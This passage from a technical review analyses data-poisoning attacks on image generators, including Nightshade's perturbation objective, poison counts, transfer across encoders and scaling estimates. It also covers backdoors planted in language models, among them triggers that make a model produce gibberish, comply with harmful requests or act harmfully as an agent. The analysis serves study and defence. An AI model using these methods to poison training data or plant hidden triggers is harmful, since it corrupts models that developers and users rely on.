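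Pan and colleagues saw a similar shift as they added poison. When poisoned pairs made up less than 5 percent of the training set, the mark appeared mostly on correct images. At 5 percent or more, it appeared mainly on images of the wrong object, and these became more common than in the training data. Stronger guidance made the model overproduce the mark even more, especially at higher levels of poison.

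None of this shows how much each factor contributed to the results for the 121 concepts. Turning guidance off and counting only images of the destination concept would remove two of the possible explanations.

### Random caption errors

Image generators learn from web captions that contain many accidental mistakes. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, found that some of these mistakes may help. They trained more than 50 models, some on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and others on Conceptual Captions, the source of the million pairs in the from-scratch poisoning test. They corrupted between 2.5 and 20 percent of the pairs, swapping the captions of randomly chosen pairs in Conceptual Captions and replacing labels with random ones in ImageNet.

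Models trained with up to about 7.5 percent corruption produced better and more varied images than models trained on the original data. FID fell, and for the models trained on captions, images matched their prompts better. More corruption made most measures worse, though some remained better than with the original data. The benefit also appeared when the team used GPT-4 to corrupt the captions and when they adapted the trained models to follow outlines or other spatial guides.

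A corruption rate of 7.5 percent is 150 times the poison share at which Shan and colleagues disrupted most images of a concept. How the errors are distributed matters. If a developer randomly mismatched 7.5 percent of the captions in the million-pair set, about 170 of the 2,260 captions for an average concept would have the wrong image. Those images would come from across the rest of the collection. If 0.23 percent of the collection shows cats, the expected number of cats among them is less than one. An attacker who adds 500 pictures of cats with captions for that concept gives the model a consistent alternative to learn.

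The two experiments also measure different things. Chen and colleagues evaluated each model on 50,000 images from a wide range of prompts or classes, so a model that failed on only one word would score almost the same as one that didn't. Their results show that random errors can be harmless overall, which is compatible with severe damage to a single concept.

Their theory assumes that the errors have no preferred direction. It models each class of images as a Gaussian distribution and adds random noise of size $\gamma$ to the encoding of the class label. For images with $d$ dimensions, the noise increases the variety of the generated images, measured as entropy, in proportion to $\gamma^2 d$. If the noise is small enough, it also brings the generated images closer to the true distribution, by an amount on the order of $\gamma^2 d / n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in the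 class. The noise helps because it keeps the model from reproducing its training examples too closely, which is less of a problem when there are more of them. Poisoned captions don't fit this theory because they pull the word toward one kind of image.

Chen and colleagues turned the finding into a training method by adding random noise to the encoded captions or labels of correctly labeled data. In one ImageNet model, this improved FID from 9.44 to 6.91. Maduabuchi, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed up on video in *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* and found that the same plain noise worked less well than noise adapted to the data. On one standard test, the video counterpart of FID was 445 with Gaussian noise and 527 with uniform noise, but 396 when they scaled the noise to the distance between each caption's encoding and its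 batch average.

Later work on wrong captions is less reassuring. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) continued training an image generator on 400,000 pictures with captions from different sources. They report that even subtle differences in caption accuracy affected what the model learned. As judged by GPT-4o, two captioning programs described objects that weren't in the picture in 17 and 20 percent of cases, and the original web captions did so in 19 percent. Yu and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. They also note that captioning programs can make systematic errors, for example about quantities and positions. Such errors resemble a poisoning attack more than randomly swapped captions do, because they repeatedly teach the model the same false association.

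Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled test in *Moving Alphabet*, training video generators on artificial clips of colored letters moving across a black background. They knew every property of each clip, so they could replace a chosen share of the statements in the captions with random false ones and measure the effect exactly. When they raised the share of false statements from 1 to 5 percent, a measure of how closely the letters matched the correct clip fell from 12.4 to 6.6 decibels.

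Chen and colleagues found a benefit at similar rates, but their percentages mean something different. Chen's team replaced whole captions and left the others intact, whereas Zheng's team corrupted individual statements within captions. A clip with two letters has about 14 properties to describe, so if each statement has a 5 percent chance of being false, about half of the captions for such clips contain at least one error. The studies also measure quality differently. In the video test, a letter in the wrong place or color counts against the model even if the clip looks good.

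Zheng and colleagues also measured color accuracy without guidance, which allows a direct check on the proportional baseline. When half of the statements were false, a model that fitted its data perfectly would have drawn the requested color about half the time. The real model did so only 21 percent of the time, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten colors. The false colors were random, so no single wrong color could have displaced the right one. The model may have learned to rely less on color words because they were so often wrong. If something similar happens when an attacker poisons "dog", many of the failures measured with CLIP would be images of neither a dog nor a cat.

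## Poisons optimized in the model's feature space

Mismatched pairs are easy to spot, and an attacker needs hundreds of them. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to avoid both problems. A Nightshade poison for "dog" is a photograph of a dog with a caption about a dog, but the photograph is slightly altered so that the model's image encoder produces nearly the same numbers for it as for a picture of a cat. They report that about 100 such pictures are as effective as more than 500 mismatched pairs.

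### The objective

Nightshade starts from a natural photograph $x$ that fits its caption and an anchor image $x^a$, a picture of the destination concept made by an image generator. The program then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < p$$

Here $F$ is the image encoder of a generator that the attacker can run, and $D$ is the distance between two encodings. Minimizing $D$ brings the encoding of the altered dog close to that of the cat. The limit $p$ keeps the dog looking like a dog. Shan and colleagues measure visible change with LPIPS, a score that compares two images by how an image-recognition network responds to them. In practice they replace the strict limit with a penalty:

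$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\lVert \delta \rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once it goes beyond, at a rate set by $\alpha$.

This can mislead a latent diffusion model because its denoising network receives only the encoder's output, not the pixels. If the altered dog image and the cat picture had identical encodings, training on either one with the same caption would change the weights in the same way, so the alteration would hide the poison without making it stronger.

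The match is only approximate because the limit on visible change leaves some dog features in the encoding. This might weaken what the model learns about cats. It might also teach the model to draw something that is neither animal, which would still count as a successful attack.

### Scattered clean data and uniform poisons

Shan and colleagues attribute the extra strength to variance. Clean pictures of dogs and their captions vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out, so the model learns the concept slowly.

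The team instead made its poisons consistent with one another. The captions center on the poisoned concept, and all the anchor images show one destination concept. The team generated the anchors by prompting the model with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", so they show a typical cat as the model already renders it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every pair pushes the weights equally far, but only a fraction $\rho$ of the push, on average, goes in the direction that determines what "dog" looks like. The rest cancels out. Then $n$ clean pairs move the weights by $n\rho_{\text{clean}}$ toward dogs, and $m$ poisons move them by $m\rho_{\text{poison}}$ toward cats. One poison counts as much as

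$$w = \frac{\rho_{\text{poison}}}{\rho_{\text{clean}}}$$

clean pairs. Since $\rho_{\text{poison}}$ can't exceed 1, a weight of 100 would require clean pairs to put no more than 1 percent of their push into the shared direction. That may be true of web images, but Shan and colleagues don't report how well the pushes line up. They did compute training gradients, which are these pushes, for a test of poison detection, so the comparison was within reach.

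Part of the effect may instead arise because poisons contradict what the model has learned. A trained model already fits its clean pairs about as well as it can, so on average they barely move the weights during an update, whereas a poison moves them a lot. Consistent with this, Shan and colleagues expect poisons to produce an unusually high training loss. But a cat captioned as a dog also contradicts what the model has learned, so this can't easily explain why Nightshade needs fewer images than the mismatched attack.

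### Results with 50 to 200 poisons

The team tested Nightshade on the same 121 concepts and four models they had used to test the mismatched pairs. They drew each destination concept at random from the same list, matching objects with objects and styles with styles. In the main tests, the attacker had a clean copy of the target model, including its encoder, which is the most favorable case for the attacker.

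With 50 poisons, Nightshade succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84 percent of the time in all four models. The mismatched attack needed 500 pairs to reach 77 percent in the model trained from scratch, so Nightshade was roughly ten times as potent per image there. Each poison took about a minute and a half to make on one graphics card, so 50 would take little more than an hour.

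Many of the images that CLIP still classified as correct were poor, such as a dog with six legs. Human raters judged only 40 percent of these images usable at 25 poisons and 20 percent at 50. If CLIP classified 20 to 30 percent of all images as correct at 50 poisons, only about 4 to 6 percent of all images were both correct and usable. The attack success rate therefore understates the harm to someone who wants a picture of a dog.

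The from-scratch model had 50 poisons against an average of 2,260 clean images per concept. If it had given every pair equal weight, it would have been wrong about 2 percent of the time. For the error rate to reach 70 to 80 percent, each poison must have counted as much as about 105 to 180 clean pairs, compared with 15 to 26 for mismatched pairs. These weights are as rough as the earlier estimates, but the measurements give good support to the claim that crafted poisons count more than clean images, at least when the attacker knows the encoder.

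The results for the finished models are more puzzling. Their updates contained only 50 to 100 clean images of a concept like "dog", yet 50 poisons worked about as well on them as on the model trained from scratch, whose training data contained 2,260. If a poison carries the same weight in both settings, the protection remaining from the original training was equivalent to adding roughly 2,000 clean images to the update, a tiny fraction of the 986,000 used in that training.

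The reported rates also vary somewhat between experiments. For Stable Diffusion XL with 200 poisons, Shan and colleagues give 96 percent in one test and 91 percent in two others, so differences of a few points elsewhere in their results may mean little.

### Uniform choice or perturbation

Nightshade differs from the mismatched attack in that it chooses more uniform material and perturbs the images. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four experiments, and Shan and colleagues report three of them.

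| | Ordinary choice of images and captions | Uniform choice of images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| **Images not perturbed** | Mismatched pairs: 500 to 1,000 needed | Not reported |
| **Images perturbed** | Adapted Glaze: about 800 needed | Nightshade: about 100 needed |

Glaze, a tool that protects an artist's style from private copies of a model, also shifts an image's encoding with a small perturbation. When it was adapted to attack a general model, it needed about 800 images to succeed, which is no better than using mismatched pairs. So perturbing images isn't enough to make them potent.

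This may be because Glaze gives each image a different target. According to *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), Glaze redraws each artwork in another style, then moves the artwork's encoding toward that of the redrawn version. The targets therefore vary in subject and composition, whereas Nightshade's are all typical pictures of one thing. This fits the variance argument, although Glaze and Nightshade differ in other respects too, and Glaze was built for style rather than objects.

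The missing experiment, which would be easy to run, is to train a model on the unperturbed anchor images with Nightshade's captions. Since a latent diffusion model learns only from encodings, these pairs should be about as potent as Nightshade's. If they were much weaker, the traces of dog left in the perturbed images would have to be causing some of the damage, and the variance argument would be in doubt.

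Even the uniform choice combines several changes. Using a single destination concept can't account for the improvement, because the mismatched attack on "dog" already did that. The captions changed, and so did the pictures, which are now typical, generated ones. The mismatched pairs had captions such as "Dog digital art" and "Animal art dog pencil drawings", whereas Nightshade picks captions whose encodings are close to the encoding of the poisoned concept alone.

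Such captions also resemble the prompt in the main test, "a photo of" followed by the concept. Nightshade might therefore score well partly because its poisons train the model on that kind of prompt.

### Varied prompts

The team tested this on Stable Diffusion XL with 200 poisons and about 320 prompts per concept. Some prompts put the poisoned concept in a new place, such as the Amazon rainforest. Others specified a back view, an unusual color or the style of a particular painter. The attack succeeded 89 to 91 percent of the time across these prompt types, compared with 91 percent for the plain prompt.

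For a harder test, the team inserted the poisoned concept into 20 prompts of more than 30 words each from a Midjourney showcase. The success rate stayed above 80 percent. The poison had evidently changed what the model draws for the word in general, so the choice of test prompt can explain only a small part of the gain.

The cross-attention maps are consistent with this but add little evidence. In Stable Diffusion 2 with 200 poisons, the map for "hat" outlined a banana and the map for "handbag" outlined a fork. Shan and colleagues show only these two examples, and if a picture contains nothing but a banana, the map for "hat" has little else to outline.

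### Evidence from uniform training images

In a later experiment, Jeong and Lee (2025) varied how similar a concept's images were while keeping the number of images fixed, which the Nightshade tests never did. Their paper, *Dominant vs. Dominated*, investigates why a prompt such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" produces the castle and no coaster. They suspected that a concept learned from similar pictures crowds out others, and that pictures of the castle all look alike while coasters come in many shapes.

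To test this, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on new concepts, each named by a made-up token and an ordinary word, as in "sks castle". For each concept they built five sets of 120 images, ranging from a set of nearly identical images to a fairly varied one. They then generated ten images for each of 100 prompts that paired the new concept with a partner concept, such as a castle with a fountain nearby. A vision-language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts. The answers gave a score from 0 to 100, which is highest when the new concept is plainly visible and its partner is missing.

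The more uniform the training images, the more the new concept tended to crowd out its partner. The trend was statistically significant in five of six combinations of concept and model, all except the arena in Stable Diffusion 2.1. It also appeared when Jeong and Lee replaced the landmarks with a cartoon character and a painter's style, and when they used a different vision-language model for scoring.

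This supports the idea behind Nightshade, that similar pictures affect a model more than the same number of varied ones. The support is indirect because the two concepts had separate words and competed within a prompt after training, whereas in a poisoning attack, poisoned and clean pictures compete during training over the same word. Jeong and Lee's uniform pictures did not have to overcome any clean pictures of an "sks castle". A closer test would keep the numbers of poisoned and clean pictures fixed and vary only how much the poisoned ones resemble one another.

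If uniform pictures influence training more, as the variance argument holds, a concept with uniform clean pictures should be harder to poison. For pictures from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, Jeong and Lee report a median distance between CLIP encodings of 0.31 for landmarks and 0.47 for everyday objects. The Eiffel Tower should then resist poisoning better than coasters if both have the same number of clean images, but nobody appears to have tested this.

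Pictures associated with named artists were about as varied as those of objects, also at 0.47, so differences in variety don't obviously explain why Shan and colleagues found styles easier to poison with mismatched pairs. However, CLIP distances may reflect a painting's subject more than its style.

### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

An attacker often won't know which encoder a developer uses. Shan and colleagues therefore made poisons with each of their four models and trained all four models on each set, using 200 poisons per concept. The table gives the attack success rates, with the attacker's models in rows and the developer's models in columns.

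| Attacker's model | From-scratch model | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Success averaged 91 percent when the poisons were made with the same model they attacked and about 83 percent when the models differed. It fell least for poisons made with Stable Diffusion XL. Shan and colleagues think this is because a better model extracts features that other models share. Success fell most for poisons made with the small from-scratch model, from 96 percent to as low as 72 percent.

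Most of the effect remains when the encoder changes, at least among these models, as expected if their encoders respond to similar visual features. This makes the attack more practical, because an attacker with a public model could still affect a developer's private one.

DeepFloyd's results are hard to explain this way. Unlike the other three models, DeepFloyd generates pixels directly and has no latent encoder that could encode a dog as a cat. It would train on the altered photograph itself, which still looks like a dog. Yet poisons made with the other models succeeded against it 79 to 90 percent of the time. Either the small pixel changes poison the network in some other way, or the explanation in terms of encodings is incomplete.

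Developers' filters and captioning programs have their own image encoders, trained for other purposes, so even though the poisons worked against four generators, that doesn't show they would also work against those tools.

### Newer models

Shan and colleagues published these results in 2023 and 2024, using models from that period or earlier. Shan's August 2025 dissertation reports the same results for the same four models. The design of image generators has since changed, and many now go through a further stage of training.

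Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) give figures for a newer model in *The Alignment Illusion*. They studied attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training that rewards a generator for images people prefer. For comparison, they also poisoned Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 during ordinary continued training, using a method they label Nightshade. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen feature appeared before and after that continued training.

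| Word in prompt and added feature | Stable Diffusion XL, clean | Stable Diffusion XL, poisoned | Stable Diffusion 3.5, clean | Stable Diffusion 3.5, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident", blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
| "attractive lady", black skin | 2% | 45% | 2% | 92% |
| "CEO", bald | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| "fruit", strawberry | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| "cat", anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |
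| "old", eyeglasses | 27% | 89% | 8% | 63% |

The poisoned models average 66 percent in Stable Diffusion XL and 75 percent in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the newer design offers no general protection against poisoned training data. However, the table does not repeat the Nightshade experiments.

These attacks have easier goals than Nightshade, which makes a model draw a cat instead of a dog. They add a feature that is compatible with the prompt. A picture of a bald CEO still shows a CEO, and clean data already contain some such pictures, so the poison conflicts much less with what the model learns from clean data. Duan and colleagues also measure success differently. They count an image as a success if at least two of three vision-language models detect the added feature, rather than if the image fails to show what the prompt asked for.

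The poison share was also much larger. At 2 percent, an update of 100,000 pairs would contain 2,000 poisons, while Nightshade needed only 50 to 200 in updates of up to that size. Duan and colleagues used 768 poisoned images in the one run they followed step by step on Stable Diffusion 3.5. After the first 128 images, every feature was already more common than in the clean model.

It's also doubtful that these poisons were disguised. Duan and colleagues explain the fast early rise by saying that the training images "directly contain the target concept", which describes an ordinary picture of a bald CEO rather than a perturbed picture of a CEO with hair. If so, the figures don't show whether perturbed images work on Stable Diffusion 3.5. A different attack, designed to implant biases, outperformed the Nightshade baseline in all 12 comparisons, mostly by less than ten points, so the baseline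 didn't show the potency that distinguishes Nightshade.

The same team found that later training can weaken such poison. They made Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw Donald Trump for prompts about a "joker" and then applied RLHF with clean data, and the effect gradually faded. But the clean RLHF used many different prompts about jokers. A developer who didn't know which word was poisoned would have no reason to concentrate on it, and RLHF on general prompts might weaken the poison less. Still, in their survey of 14 popular generators, every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through RLHF. None of the Nightshade experiments included that stage.

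## Poison count, poison share and growing training sets

Nightshade succeeded with 50 to 200 poisons in training runs of a million image-caption pairs or fewer. Commercial training sets are hundreds or thousands of times larger. How much the larger size protects a model depends on whether the number of poisons needed grows with the training set.

### One attack, three measures

Researchers measure the amount of poison in an attack in three ways. Poison count is the number $p$ of poisoned pairs in the training set. Poison share is $p/N$, where $N$ is the total number of pairs in the set. Concept share, used in the proportional baseline, is $p/(p+c)$, where $c$ is the number of clean pairs about the poisoned concept.

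The table describes 100 poisons aimed at one concept using each measure. For the from-scratch model, it uses the average of 2,260 clean images per concept. For the other two cases, it uses an assumed frequency for "dog" of 0.1 percent of captions.

| Training data | Poison count | Poison share | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of 100,000 pairs | 100 | 0.1% | 50% |
| From-scratch model, 1 million pairs | 100 | 0.01% | 4.2% |
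| Full training set, 600 million pairs | 100 | 0.000017% | 0.017% |

So the same 100 files could make up half of the pairs about dogs in an update, or 1/6,000 of those in a full training set.

A poison share also means little without the size of the training set. *TooBad* (2026) describes a trigger-based attack on diffusion models that worked 68.4 percent of the time at a poison share of 0.2 percent, where earlier methods never worked. In a training set of 600 million pairs, that share would be 1.2 million images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), 1,000 poisoned images changed how a CLIP model classified a chosen picture in 60 percent of attempts. Those images made up 0.00025 percent of the training set, a share 800 times smaller than in *TooBad*, and one person could plausibly make that many.

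There is some reason to expect concept share to matter most for an ordinary word. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines when image generators copy their training pictures instead of producing new ones. Copying depended on how densely the training data covered the neighborhood of a picture, as well as on the total number of pictures. A single model could copy in sparse regions and produce new images in dense ones. The study concerns copying rather than poisoning, but the result fits the idea that a large training set can still leave particular concepts with little protection.

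### The 2 percent rule

Shan and colleagues added clean pairs related to the poisoned concept to the from-scratch model's training data and measured how many Nightshade poisons an attacker then needed for a success rate above 90 percent. The number of poisons needed rose linearly with the number of clean related images and averaged 2 percent of it.

This is the most direct evidence about dilution in image generators. It supports the view that poisoned and clean pairs have opposing effects on what a model draws for a word, and that adding clean pairs keeps weakening the poison. It also shows that a poisoned pair can have far more influence than a clean one. Under the proportional baseline, if a model draws the wrong thing 90 percent of the time, the poisoned pairs together have nine times the weight of the clean pairs. If there are only 2 percent as many poisoned pairs as clean ones, each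 must count as much as 450 clean pairs.

That weight is well above the 105 to 180 implied by the main Nightshade results, so the two experiments are somewhat inconsistent. Under the 2 percent rule, about 45 poisons should be enough for 90 percent success on a concept with 2,260 clean images. But in the main test 50 poisons achieved only 70 to 80 percent, and the team reports 96 percent for 200 poisons in that model. Reaching 90 percent on an average concept therefore probably took between 50 and 200 poisons, or 2 to 9 percent of the number of clean images.

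One possible explanation is that a linear relationship need not be a proportional one. An attacker may need some minimum number of poisons $p_0$ to teach the model anything, plus a further number for each clean image that works against them:

$$p_{\text{needed}} = p_0 + r\,c$$

If $p_0$ is large, the number of poisons needed, as a percentage of clean images, starts high and falls as clean images accumulate. For example, if $p_0$ is 50 and $r$ is 1 percent, a concept with 2,260 clean images would need 73 poisons (3.2 percent), and one with 10,000 would need 150 (1.5 percent). Shan and colleagues report the average percentage but not the slope $r$, which matters far more at large scale.

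### Extrapolating to full-size training sets

If the 2 percent rule holds, 100 poisons are enough only for a concept with up to about 5,000 clean related images, and 500 poisons only for one with up to about 25,000. Hardly any popular prompt word is that rare in a set of 600 million pairs. The table applies the rule to LAION-Aesthetic and to a hypothetical set ten times as large with the same mix of captions. It uses semantic frequency except for "dog", where only word frequency is available, so the figures for "dog" are probably too low.

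| Concept | Clean images, 600 million pairs | Poisons needed | Clean images, 6 billion pairs | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 720,000 | 14,400 |
| fantasy | 282,000 | 5,640 | 2,820,000 | 56,400 |
| dog | 600,000 | 12,000 | 6,000,000 | 120,000 |
| neon | 5,580,000 | 111,600 | 55,800,000 | 1,116,000 |
| portrait | 19,680,000 | 393,600 | 196,800,000 | 3,936,000 |

These numbers extrapolate from a model trained on one million images to sets 600 and 6,000 times as large, and nobody has tested the rule at anything like that scale. If the slope is 1 percent or less, the attacker needs at most half as many poisons. The line could also flatten if clean images become redundant in large numbers, as the diminishing returns from extra training images might suggest. On the other hand, the main Nightshade results suggest that 2 percent may be too low, and the attacker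 in the test had the target model's own encoder.

Still, the rule changes how to read the claim that about 100 poisons can corrupt a concept. For "dog" in a model trained from scratch on 600 million pairs, the best available estimate is about 12,000 poisons. That is only 0.002 percent of the training set, so Shan and colleagues are right that an attacker needs to poison far less than 1 percent of it. But one artist is unlikely to have 12,000 pictures of dogs, and even less likely to get them all into a training set.

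Computing 12,000 poisons would be the easy part, taking one graphics card about 13 days at 94 seconds each. Many people could also share the work. If one in 20 of the 250,000 early downloads of Nightshade led to a single poisoned dog image in the training set, the total would be 12,500. The participants would probably have to agree on a destination concept, because much of a poison's strength seems to come from its similarity to the others. Shan and colleagues suggest that content owners could coordinate this way, for example by all choosing "mermaid".

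Mismatched pairs would be far less practical at this scale. The attack on the from-scratch model took 1,000 of them to reach 92 percent success with 2,260 clean images, a ratio of 44 percent. If that ratio held, an attack on "dog" in the full set would take about 265,000 pairs. At large scale, the attack therefore depends almost entirely on how much more a crafted poison sample influences training than a clean image does.

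### Full retraining and repeated updates

The rule comes from a model trained on clean and poisoned data in one run, and it fails for updates to a trained model. An update of 100,000 pairs contains about 100 clean captions that mention dogs, so two poisons should be enough under the rule. Counting the average of 986,000 clean images from the original training instead raises the prediction to almost 20,000. Stable Diffusion XL actually needed up to 200.

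A developer's training schedule can therefore matter more than the total amount of data. If a developer collects a billion pairs over several years and trains a new model on all of them, an attack on "dog" would take about 20,000 poisons by the 2 percent rule. If the developer instead feeds the same pairs to an existing model in small updates, an attacker needs to overcome only the clean dog pairs in one update, plus whatever protection remains from earlier training. Larger updates reduce this advantage. An update with 100 million pairs would contain about 100,000 clean captions that mention dogs, so the attack would take around 2,000 poisons even without any protection from earlier training.

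Model updates after the attack also add clean data, which might repair the damage. Shan and colleagues tested this with a Stable Diffusion 2 model they had successfully poisoned with 500 samples. They trained it further on randomly chosen clean pairs from LAION-5B. The attack's success rate fell as they added clean data, but was still 84 percent after 200,000 pairs.

This persistence is less remarkable than it sounds, because very few of the 200,000 clean pairs concerned the poisoned concept. At a frequency of 0.1 percent, only 200 would have mentioned dogs. At the average semantic frequency of the attacked concepts, about 0.16 percent, about 330 would have been related. Both numbers are smaller than the number of poisons that taught the model the false association. The test shows that general clean training repairs a single word slowly, but it didn't measure the effect of training on 5,000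 or 200,000 clean pictures of dogs.

Work on language models suggests that targeted repair could be much faster. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave GPT-3.5-turbo a hidden tendency to switch from English to German. Further training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack's success to below 30 percent. But those examples addressed the exact behavior the attack had taught. A developer who discovers that "dog" produces cats could similarly train the model further on clean pictures of dogs.

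### A near-constant number for secret triggers

The main experiments by Souly and colleagues seem to contradict the 2 percent rule. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt language models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the amount that uses computing power most efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into each training set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

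The poison gave the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

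Model size and data size grew together in most of these runs, so the dilution could have been offset if larger models learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the data address this for the two smaller models, and the result held. A further test used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. The team took copies of it after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and gave each the same poison at the same learning rate. All three acquired the backdoor after about four batches of poison, even though the last copy had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

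Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, so that it would comply when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisons and hardly at all on the clean data. The equation that best fitted the results was

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \cdot N^{-0.86^{\,p}}$$

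where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $p$ the number of poisons. By this formula, reaching 80 percent success takes about 30 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The 2 percent rule would multiply the requirement by 100 over the same range. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit about as well, so the exact form shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the weak dependence on dataset size is clear from the raw results. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the language-switching attack passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisons at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples alike.

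The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more. When the team lowered it by a factor of 16 in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number needed barely changes as clean data grow, provided the training method stays the same.

More complex behavior may also need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests backdoors that make a language model take harmful actions as an agent. At poison shares of 0.01 and 0.0005 percent, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after the final stage of training. If the share refers to tokens, 0.0005 percent of the largest training set in that study is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that taught a model to output gibberish. These were single runs, but they suggest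 that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

### Why a word differs from a trigger

The two sets of results are consistent because the amount of poison needed depends on how much clean data contradicts it. Almost nobody else writes a secret trigger phrase, so the model has practically no clean documents from which to learn what should follow it, even if the training set grows by a billion documents. In the formula above, $c$ therefore stays at zero, and the attacker needs only the minimum $p_0$.

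An ordinary word is different because the number of clean images that use it grows with the dataset. If the word appears in a fraction $f$ of captions, then $c = fN$, and the requirement becomes

$$p_{\text{needed}} = p_0 + r f N$$

The second term soon dominates for "dog" but may stay small for a very rare concept, so an attack on an obscure style could behave almost like an attack with a trigger. The formula is only a simple way to combine the two findings, and no experiment has varied $f$ and $N$ separately over a wide range.

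The two cases differ in concept share. The poisoned documents make up nearly 100 percent of the training data about a secret trigger, whatever the size of the training set, but 100 poisoned dog images make up a smaller share of the dog images as clean ones accumulate.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list included the name "Michael". The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. But after the team added 100,000 ordinary lists requested without the name, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for control prompts.

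Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model link the hidden trait to the name. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so that data alone can't show which of them goes with the trait. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, which would lead the model to associate the trait with the name. Removing the name from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect. Clean data also strengthened the poisoning in a small image classifier trained on 500 digits with a white patch, all falsely labeled 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised the share of other patched digits classified as 7 from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

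Image generators might show both effects. Clean pictures of dogs weaken the poison, but clean pictures of other things could help the model learn that only the word "dog" goes with the mislabeled cat pictures. The damage would then become more specific to that word as the amount of unrelated data grew. This is speculation, since Clarke and colleagues didn't test image generators, but it is another reason not to assume that all clean data protects the model.

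Results from CLIP also suggest that attack success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the training data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poison share fixed while the dataset grew. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisons and then leveled off, whereas it should have stayed constant if the share determined it. For attacks on one chosen image, 35 poisons were enough to reach the plateau. A single image, like a trigger, has little clean data of its own to counteract the poison.

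So the findings of Souly and colleagues don't show what happens to an ordinary word. The 2025 International AI Safety Report treats them as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats. That is a fair reading for secret triggers, but for a word such as "dog", the only direct measurement, by Shan and colleagues, found that clean data about the concept do dilute the poison.

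Damage to a model's overall quality seems to follow the poison share instead. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share $\epsilon$ of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

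with values of $C$ and $a$ that changed with model size and training time. A fixed number of corrupted documents would therefore do less general harm in a larger training set. Their poison had no trigger or target, so this doesn't conflict with a fixed number being enough for a backdoor.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A theoretical argument also links the amount of poison a model can withstand to the amount of clean data it needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient possible learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, then no defense can tolerate more than about

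$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. "About" means up to a constant factor that the conjecture doesn't specify. The intuition is that if one in every $n$ examples is poisoned, then any sample large enough to learn from will probably contain poison.

The conjecture rests on several premises, and not all of them match an attack on an image generator:

- The task is classification, and the limit applies to one input at a time. An image generator has no single correct output, although a test that asks whether the picture shows a dog turns its output into something similar.
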